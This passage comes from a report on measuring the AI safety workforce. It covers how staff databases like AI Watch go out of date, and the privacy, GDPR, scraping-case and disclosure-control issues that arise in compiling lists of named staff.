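The model also gives a rough estimate of how many blank end dates are unrecorded departures. The database has 7,952 positions with a start date. If people left at a rate of 0.15 from the day they started, about 3,600 of those positions would still have been open in June 2024. The database shows at least 5,063 as open, so in roughly 1,500 of them, or 29%, the person would already have left. The estimate covers the whole database, including the animal charities, and a higher leaving rate would make it larger.

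An old list misstates the makeup of the field if some groups have grown faster than others. Suppose a list has 100 nonprofit staff and 100 company staff. If both groups grow at the same rate, the split is still 50:50 after 18 months, even if many individuals have come and gone. If the nonprofits grow by 10% a year and the companies by 60%, there are 115 nonprofit staff and 202 company staff after 18 months. The companies' share is then 64%, but the old list still gives 50%. Old lists therefore tend to understate the share of whichever employers, cities and countries have grown fastest.

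### Late changes to profiles

A LinkedIn search run today can also be out of date, because members have to update their own profiles. If everyone added a new job exactly three months after starting it, today's search would give the same result as a complete list that is three months old. By the formulas above, it would list about 4% of people at an employer they had left and miss 8% of present staff. A six-month delay would give the 7% and 16% in the first row of the table.

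Some people update their profiles on their first day in a new job, and others never do. The research by Nicholas Bloom's team on reworded job histories suggests that people edit their profiles when they have something to gain, though it covers old jobs and doesn't show how long people take to add a new one. Someone who leaves a safety organization without another job has little reason to record the departure, so profiles probably show new jobs sooner than they show exits.

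A single copy of a profile doesn't show how late the member updated it, because it gives the date a job started but not the date the member added it. A compiler would have to collect the same profiles every month and note when each new job first appears. An easier check is to count how many of the people removed from a small nonprofit's team page still list it as their current employer on their profiles.

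Profiles and team pages can also disagree in ways that are hard to interpret. In June 2025 contributors to AI Watch found three people on the team page of ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, and four others who listed apparently current jobs there on LinkedIn. One of the four was an operations manager who had started that month, so the team page was probably out of date. Another was a part-time teacher who had started in June 2023. The organization may not list its part-time teachers, or the teacher may have left without updating the profile.

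### Checks and review dates

Most of the ways AI Watch guards against outdated records are simple enough for other compilers to copy. Contributors usually cite an archived copy of a team page instead of the live one, so later readers can see what they saw. AI Watch's files include a program that has the Wayback Machine save a new copy of every organization's team page. Running the program regularly shortens the gaps between copies, which gives more precise dates for when people joined and left.

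Contributors also write review dates beside many records, such as "Reviewed on 2025-05-20". These make a blank end date less ambiguous, since they show that somebody recently found evidence that the person was still there. But contributors write the dates as comments, which the database ignores when it loads the files, so they don't appear on the website. LLMpeople does better, since readers can see its review dates.

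A recent review of a record helps only if the source is recent too. The seven people listed at Median Group, a small research group, were all on its team page in 2018 or 2019 and again in March 2025. Either none of them left in that time or nobody edited the page, and the review date doesn't show which.

The guide for contributors to AI Watch includes several automatic checks. They look for:

- people at one organization who share a last name, which can reveal duplicates such as the two Barneses;
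- the same person, organization and title entered twice;
- anyone with two or more open positions at one organization, such as Critch;
- organizations with jobs dated later than their last major update, which suggests that someone forgot to change the update date.

These checks work within one organization, so they can't catch a person with open positions at both Ought and Elicit. Searching for open positions across organizations would find such cases, but it would also flag every adviser and board member with several legitimate roles, and somebody would have to sort them by hand. No internal check can find a person who left for an employer outside the database, so somebody has to look at the team page again. At the rates used above, a compiler would have to recheck the page about every four months to miss no more than a tenth of present staff.

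A better design would replace the blank end date with a "last seen" date, the date of the latest page or profile showing the person in the job. The compiler could then use old records without treating them as current. At a leaving rate of 0.15 a year, someone last seen two years ago has a 74% chance of still being there, and someone last seen three months ago has a 96% chance. A list with 50 people in each group would contain about 85 current staff (37 plus 48). That estimate leaves out everyone hired since the compiler last looked. It also treats a ten-week fellow and a tenured professor as equally likely to leave, so using a separate leaving rate for each kind of job would improve it.

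## Privacy, data protection law and personal safety

A compiler who rechecks everyone's page every few months gets more accurate data, but also a longer and more detailed file on each person. Collecting these facts in one place can do harm, even though the people or their employers published most of them.

### How a collection of public facts can harm people

Suppose the invented institute's office manager has her name and photograph on its team page. A conference programme gives the city she lives in, and her LinkedIn profile lists her previous employers. Someone with a grudge against the institute would have to find each page and work out that all three are about the same woman. A database that combines them would show all this information to anyone who searches for her name.

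The database also keeps facts that she has since withdrawn. Archived copies are the best way to date a record, but if a stranger starts to harass her and the institute removes her from its page, the compiler still has the old version.

AI Watch would label a person's job as AI safety even if she had no opinion on AI risk. A later employer, or someone hostile to the field, could mistake that label for a statement of her beliefs.

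Combining public records can reveal things about people that nobody published. The Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022) describes how hiQ Labs, a data company, used bots to collect job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles. It then sold employers a product that predicted which of their employees were most likely to be recruited away, though none of those employees had announced that they were thinking of leaving. An employer might offer such a person a bonus, but LinkedIn argued that the employer might instead restrict their access to sensitive information or dismiss them.

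### AI Watch's removal policy

Anyone who wants to come off AI Watch has to email Vipul Naik, who funds it. The maintainers currently honour requests that meet two conditions:

1. There is a reasonable justification for keeping the information from the public. Their example is someone moving into mental health work, whose future clients should not be able to look up their personal information.
2. The information isn't easy to find elsewhere, for example on the organization's website, the person's LinkedIn profile or in media coverage, or else it is already on its way out of those places.

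A request must meet both conditions to succeed, and even then it may fail, because the policy is not formal or binding and the maintainers can change it without notice.

The best argument against AI Watch deleting records on request is that people who work on AI safety have influence. They advise governments and test models before release, and some move between AI companies and the bodies that scrutinize them. A journalist who wants to know whether a government adviser used to work for an AI company needs a record that the adviser can't edit. Profiles are a poor substitute because people can reword their past jobs. If AI Watch deleted records on request, the awkward ones would probably go first. When a fact is still on someone's own LinkedIn page, deleting it from AI Watch protects them very little.

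The first objection is that the condition about other sources requires the person asking to get her name off her old employer's site and perhaps out of forum posts that other people wrote. If two databases both had this condition, each could refuse her because the other still listed her. AI Watch makes an exception for information that is being removed elsewhere, but this would help only once the other database had agreed to delete it. She also has to give her reason to a stranger, and the reason may be more sensitive than the record. Even if her request succeeds, old copies of the record may remain, because anyone can download AI Watch's files.

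There is a strong case for keeping a permanent record of directors, policy advisers and senior researchers, but a weak one for interns, office managers and people who left after a few months. AI Watch's policy treats them all the same. It would be better to remove junior and support staff on request, and to ask for a reason only from people with some influence over policy or how AI companies behave.

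### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, with no general exception for information that is already public. The UK has kept a very similar version. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, explains that the GDPR applies to web scraping (copying data from web pages automatically) whenever this includes collecting, storing, organizing or retrieving personal data. The GDPR also covers a spreadsheet of names typed in by hand. Its exemption for purely personal activities doesn't extend to a database that its owner publishes on the open web.

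European data protection law also applies to compilers outside Europe who offer services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. Recording the job changes of researchers in Paris year after year is arguably monitoring. The United States has no comparable national law.

A compiler needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is impractical, because the compiler would have to ask everyone before recording them. The usual alternative is "legitimate interests", which requires that the purpose is lawful, that the data are necessary for it, and that the interests of the people recorded don't outweigh the compiler's. Counting safety staff by country is a reasonable purpose that requires recording people's employers and workplaces, but not their photographs, private email addresses or, unless education is part of the question, former universities.

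The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that scraping often happens without people's knowledge. *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the draft treats legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis for scraping and effectively rules out consent. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, by another law firm, Reed Smith, picks out safeguards that help a scraper pass the balancing test, including opt-out tools, published lists of the sites scraped, and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Someone compiling a list of AI safety staff could easily adopt all of these. But the draft, which is open for consultation until 30 October 2026, covers private organizations that train generative AI, as Revera's *EDPB Opens Public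 Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* explains, so it applies to a staff count only by analogy.

The GDPR protects some kinds of data more strictly, including political opinions and philosophical beliefs. A job at a research institute doesn't normally reveal either, but a database column that assigns each person a cause is more likely to, especially if the cause is a campaign such as PauseAI. There is an exception for beliefs that people have clearly made public themselves, but an office manager listed on a team page has not done so.

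#### Telling people, and letting them object

Article 14 of the GDPR applies to anyone who compiles personal data from sources other than the people concerned. Within a month, the compiler must tell those people who holds their data, why, where it came from and what rights they have. The compiler is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, particularly for research or statistics, but must then protect people's rights in other ways, such as by publishing a notice.

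The exemption from notifying people is easy to justify for a study of millions of profiles, but harder for a field of about 1,100 people, whom one person could message in a few days. However, the compiler would first have to collect their email addresses, which is more intrusive than collecting job titles. A sensible compromise is to publish a notice and ask the organizations to pass it on to their staff. Telling people would also improve the data, since insiders corrected some of Stephen McAleese's staff numbers only after he had posted them.

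Under the GDPR, people can also object, on grounds related to their own situation, to a compiler who relies on legitimate interests. The compiler then has to stop using their data unless there are compelling reasons to continue. This nearly reverses AI Watch's policy, because the compiler has to justify keeping the record and people don't have to show that the information is hard to find elsewhere. Where the GDPR applies, a policy like AI Watch's probably wouldn't meet its requirements.

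Data protection law gives research some exemptions. Researchers with safeguards in place can reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and refuse to delete it if deletion would seriously impair the research. Individual countries can relax the rules further. It is less clear that a volunteer with a spreadsheet is doing scientific research in the legal sense than that a university department with an ethics committee is. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) is a draft, which the board adopted in April for public consultation.

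### What the LinkedIn cases decided

Some compilers copy profiles automatically, and others buy copies from companies that do. Three cases are often cited on whether this is legal, but none involved a non-commercial researcher.

#### hiQ

LinkedIn told hiQ to stop copying profiles in May 2017, and hiQ sued. A district court ordered LinkedIn not to block hiQ while the case continued. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld that order. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and the judges reasoned that this concept does not apply to a page anyone with a web browser can open. But they were reviewing a temporary order, so they only had to decide whether hiQ had raised serious legal questions. They also noted that claims such as breach of contract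 or breach of privacy might still succeed.

The later rulings in the case favoured LinkedIn. According to Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022), the district court lifted the order in August 2022 because hiQ was by then essentially defunct. That autumn the court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, but left open whether LinkedIn had given up its right to complain (Neuburger, 2022, *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*). LinkedIn staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, and one had won an award there.

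The parties settled in December. In LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment, the deletion of its profile data and software, and a ban on automated access to LinkedIn, logged in or not. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out that the ban does not expressly distinguish between public and password-protected pages. The ban binds only hiQ and people acting with it, and Morgan Lewis notes that it has no value as a precedent.

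A researcher who copies public pages in the western United States probably doesn't break the anti-hacking law. But researchers with a LinkedIn account have accepted the User Agreement, and may be breaking a contract if they copy pages automatically, even if they make no money from it. Looking up a few hundred people by hand is much safer.

Being non-commercial can be a disadvantage for a researcher whom LinkedIn blocks. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the judges let hiQ keep its access largely because its business would otherwise have collapsed, and a non-commercial researcher could not make that argument. The judges also doubted that members with public profiles expect much privacy, but nobody whose profile hiQ had copied was a party to the case.

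#### Proxycurl

In January 2025, LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, which sold profile data to developers, alleging hundreds of thousands of fake accounts and the scraping of millions of profiles. Bright Data, another scraping company, quotes these allegations in *Proxycurl Alternatives for LinkedIn Scraping in 2025*. Proxycurl closed that July. Its founder wrote in Nubela's *Proxycurl Shuts Down. Thank you* (2025) that such a fight could not be won, because even successful defendants in America usually pay their own lawyers and LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft. Social Media Today reports that Proxycurl had to delete all the LinkedIn data it had obtained without authorization and send the court's injunction to its customers.

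No court ruled on whether copying public profiles was lawful, so the case doesn't settle that question for researchers who do their own copying. It does show that researchers who buy data risk losing their supplier, after which nobody could repeat the study from the same source.

LinkedIn's vice-president for legal affairs claimed, in a statement quoted by DIGIT, that all of the company's suits against scrapers had ended in judgments prohibiting scraping. That record is weaker than it sounds, because hiQ and Proxycurl both settled. ProAPIs also reached an agreement in principle four months after LinkedIn sued it, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026). These outcomes mostly show how expensive it is to fight LinkedIn in court.

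#### Kaspr

The French case is the only one of the three about the people whose data a company had copied. Kaspr sells a browser extension that gives customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit, and had a database of about 160 million contacts. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined it €240,000 in December 2024. CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024) sets out four breaches:

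- Kaspr collected contact details that members had chosen to show only to their own connections and those connections' contacts.
- It kept details for five years from each update, and an update usually followed a change of job.
- It told nobody until 2022, four years after the extension's launch, and then only by an email in English.
- When people asked where it had found their details, it answered only that the sources were public.

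The regulator treated collecting details that members had left visible to everyone as lawful. That helps a researcher who reads public profiles, but the other three breaches also involved public data, and a researcher could commit any of them. Kaspr would never have reached the deletion date for someone who changed jobs every three years, and a compiler who restarts the deletion date at every recheck has the same problem. AI Watch does better than Kaspr on sources, because many of its records cite the page they came from.

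The decision concerned contact details rather than career histories, and it didn't test the research exemptions. In March 2026 the CNIL closed its order, which had threatened a further €10,000 for each day of delay. Kaspr had chosen to delete its database and stop collecting anything from LinkedIn (CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026)).

### Threats and approaches to staff

A list of people who work on AI may interest activists who want to intimidate them and foreign agencies that want their secrets. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a threat that it linked to a former member of an activist group. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2021 that fake LinkedIn profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people over five years. Neither case is evidence that anyone has used a list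 of AI safety staff in this way, but such a list would make it easier to choose targets.

How much a community database helps a foreign agent depends on what other information is available. LinkedIn sells recruiters a tool that lets them follow people and get an alert when someone edits a profile, without that person's knowledge, though members can switch the alerts off. If people have full profiles, a foreign agent posing as a recruiter would learn little more about them from a community database. The extra risk falls mainly on people who chose not to have a profile but whose careers a compiler has pieced together from old team pages. Compilers are also proudest of finding these records, because other sources miss them.

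### What removal does to the data

Removing names lowers coverage, probably unevenly. The people with the most to fear from being listed might be security staff, people who have already been harassed, and researchers with family in a country whose government pressures relatives.

Suppose a list has 200 people, and 40 of them have undergraduate degrees from China. If half of those 40 and a tenth of the other 160 ask to be removed, the list keeps 20 people with Chinese degrees and 144 others. The share with Chinese degrees falls from 20% to 12%, although nobody has changed jobs. A reader who compared the two editions might conclude that Chinese researchers were leaving the field.

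The compiler can limit the damage by publishing the number of removals without any details. With 36 removals among 200 people, the true share lies between 20/200 and 56/200, or 10% and 28%. That range is wide, but readers given only the 12% for the remaining 164 people would not know that anyone was missing. Similarly, when an organization takes down its whole team page, a compiler can delete the names and keep a note that the page listed 60 staff on a certain date.

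### Totals that describe one person

Leaving out names doesn't always hide people. In the EA Forum copy of McAleese's technical table, 21 of the 70 rows have three full-time equivalents (FTE) or fewer. Five have just one, and two of those five give the researcher's name as the organization. Adding columns for country and degree to these rows would in effect publish a short biography of each person, which anyone could match to a name on the organization's website.

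Larger organizations have the same problem when a table divides their staff further. Splitting the 66 active organizations by doctorate, master's and lower qualifications gives 198 cells for about 600 FTE, an average of about three per cell, before any split by country.

Secure Privacy's *EDPB Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, a software company's blog post, summarizes a test of anonymity from another set of draft EDPB guidelines. Data passes if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the person, or infer something new about them. Staff tables are prone to all three failures:

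- A cell showing one person with an Iranian degree at a named institute isolates that person.
- The institute's team page lets a reader link the cell to a name.
- If all six researchers at an organization have doctorates, a reader who knows that someone works there can infer that they have one, even though six is not a very small number.

Comparing two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal personal information. If an organization has 12 staff and four doctorates in March, and 13 staff and five doctorates in June, the person who joined has a doctorate, and archived copies of the team page show who that person is.

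### Protections and their costs

The most common protection is a minimum cell size, which means hiding any number below some threshold. Applied to the staff numbers in McAleese's 70 rows, it has this effect:

| Smallest number shown | Rows hidden | FTE hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 48 (7%) |
| 5 | 26 | 68 (10%) |
| 10 | 44 | 170 (26%) |

A threshold of five hides only a tenth of the FTE but more than a third of the organizations. Of the 26 hidden rows, 17 are organizations founded in 2023 or later, so readers would lose most of the evidence on new groups. A compiler can combine the hidden organizations into one row, which keeps the total correct without showing the detail for each.

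Hiding one number in a table is often not enough if the total is still printed. In the country breakdown of McAleese's table, for example, Switzerland has three of the 33 FTE in "other countries". If the compiler hides only the Swiss figure, readers can still find it by subtracting the other figures, which add up to 30, from the total. The compiler has to hide a second country's figure or merge Switzerland with another country.

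Leaving out names makes it harder for other people to check the work. Commenters could correct McAleese's figures because he named the organizations, and they could have done more with lists of people. Without names, a second compiler can't remove duplicates when someone appears under two employers, or use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people both have missed. Replacing names with codes doesn't protect people's identities if readers can work out the method, since they could run every name on a team page through it and look for matches. A better compromise is to publish the totals and the counting rules, keep the named file private, and show it to one or two outside checkers who agree not to copy it.

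Deletion dates protect people from old records, but they also prevent later corrections. Once the names are deleted, nobody can recount the staff under a different definition of safety work, as comparing McAleese's and Olson's counts of company staff requires, or follow the same people over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did for six years. A two-year deletion rule would have made their study impossible. A compiler who plans such a study can set a longer retention period at the start, explain why, and count it from the day of collection.
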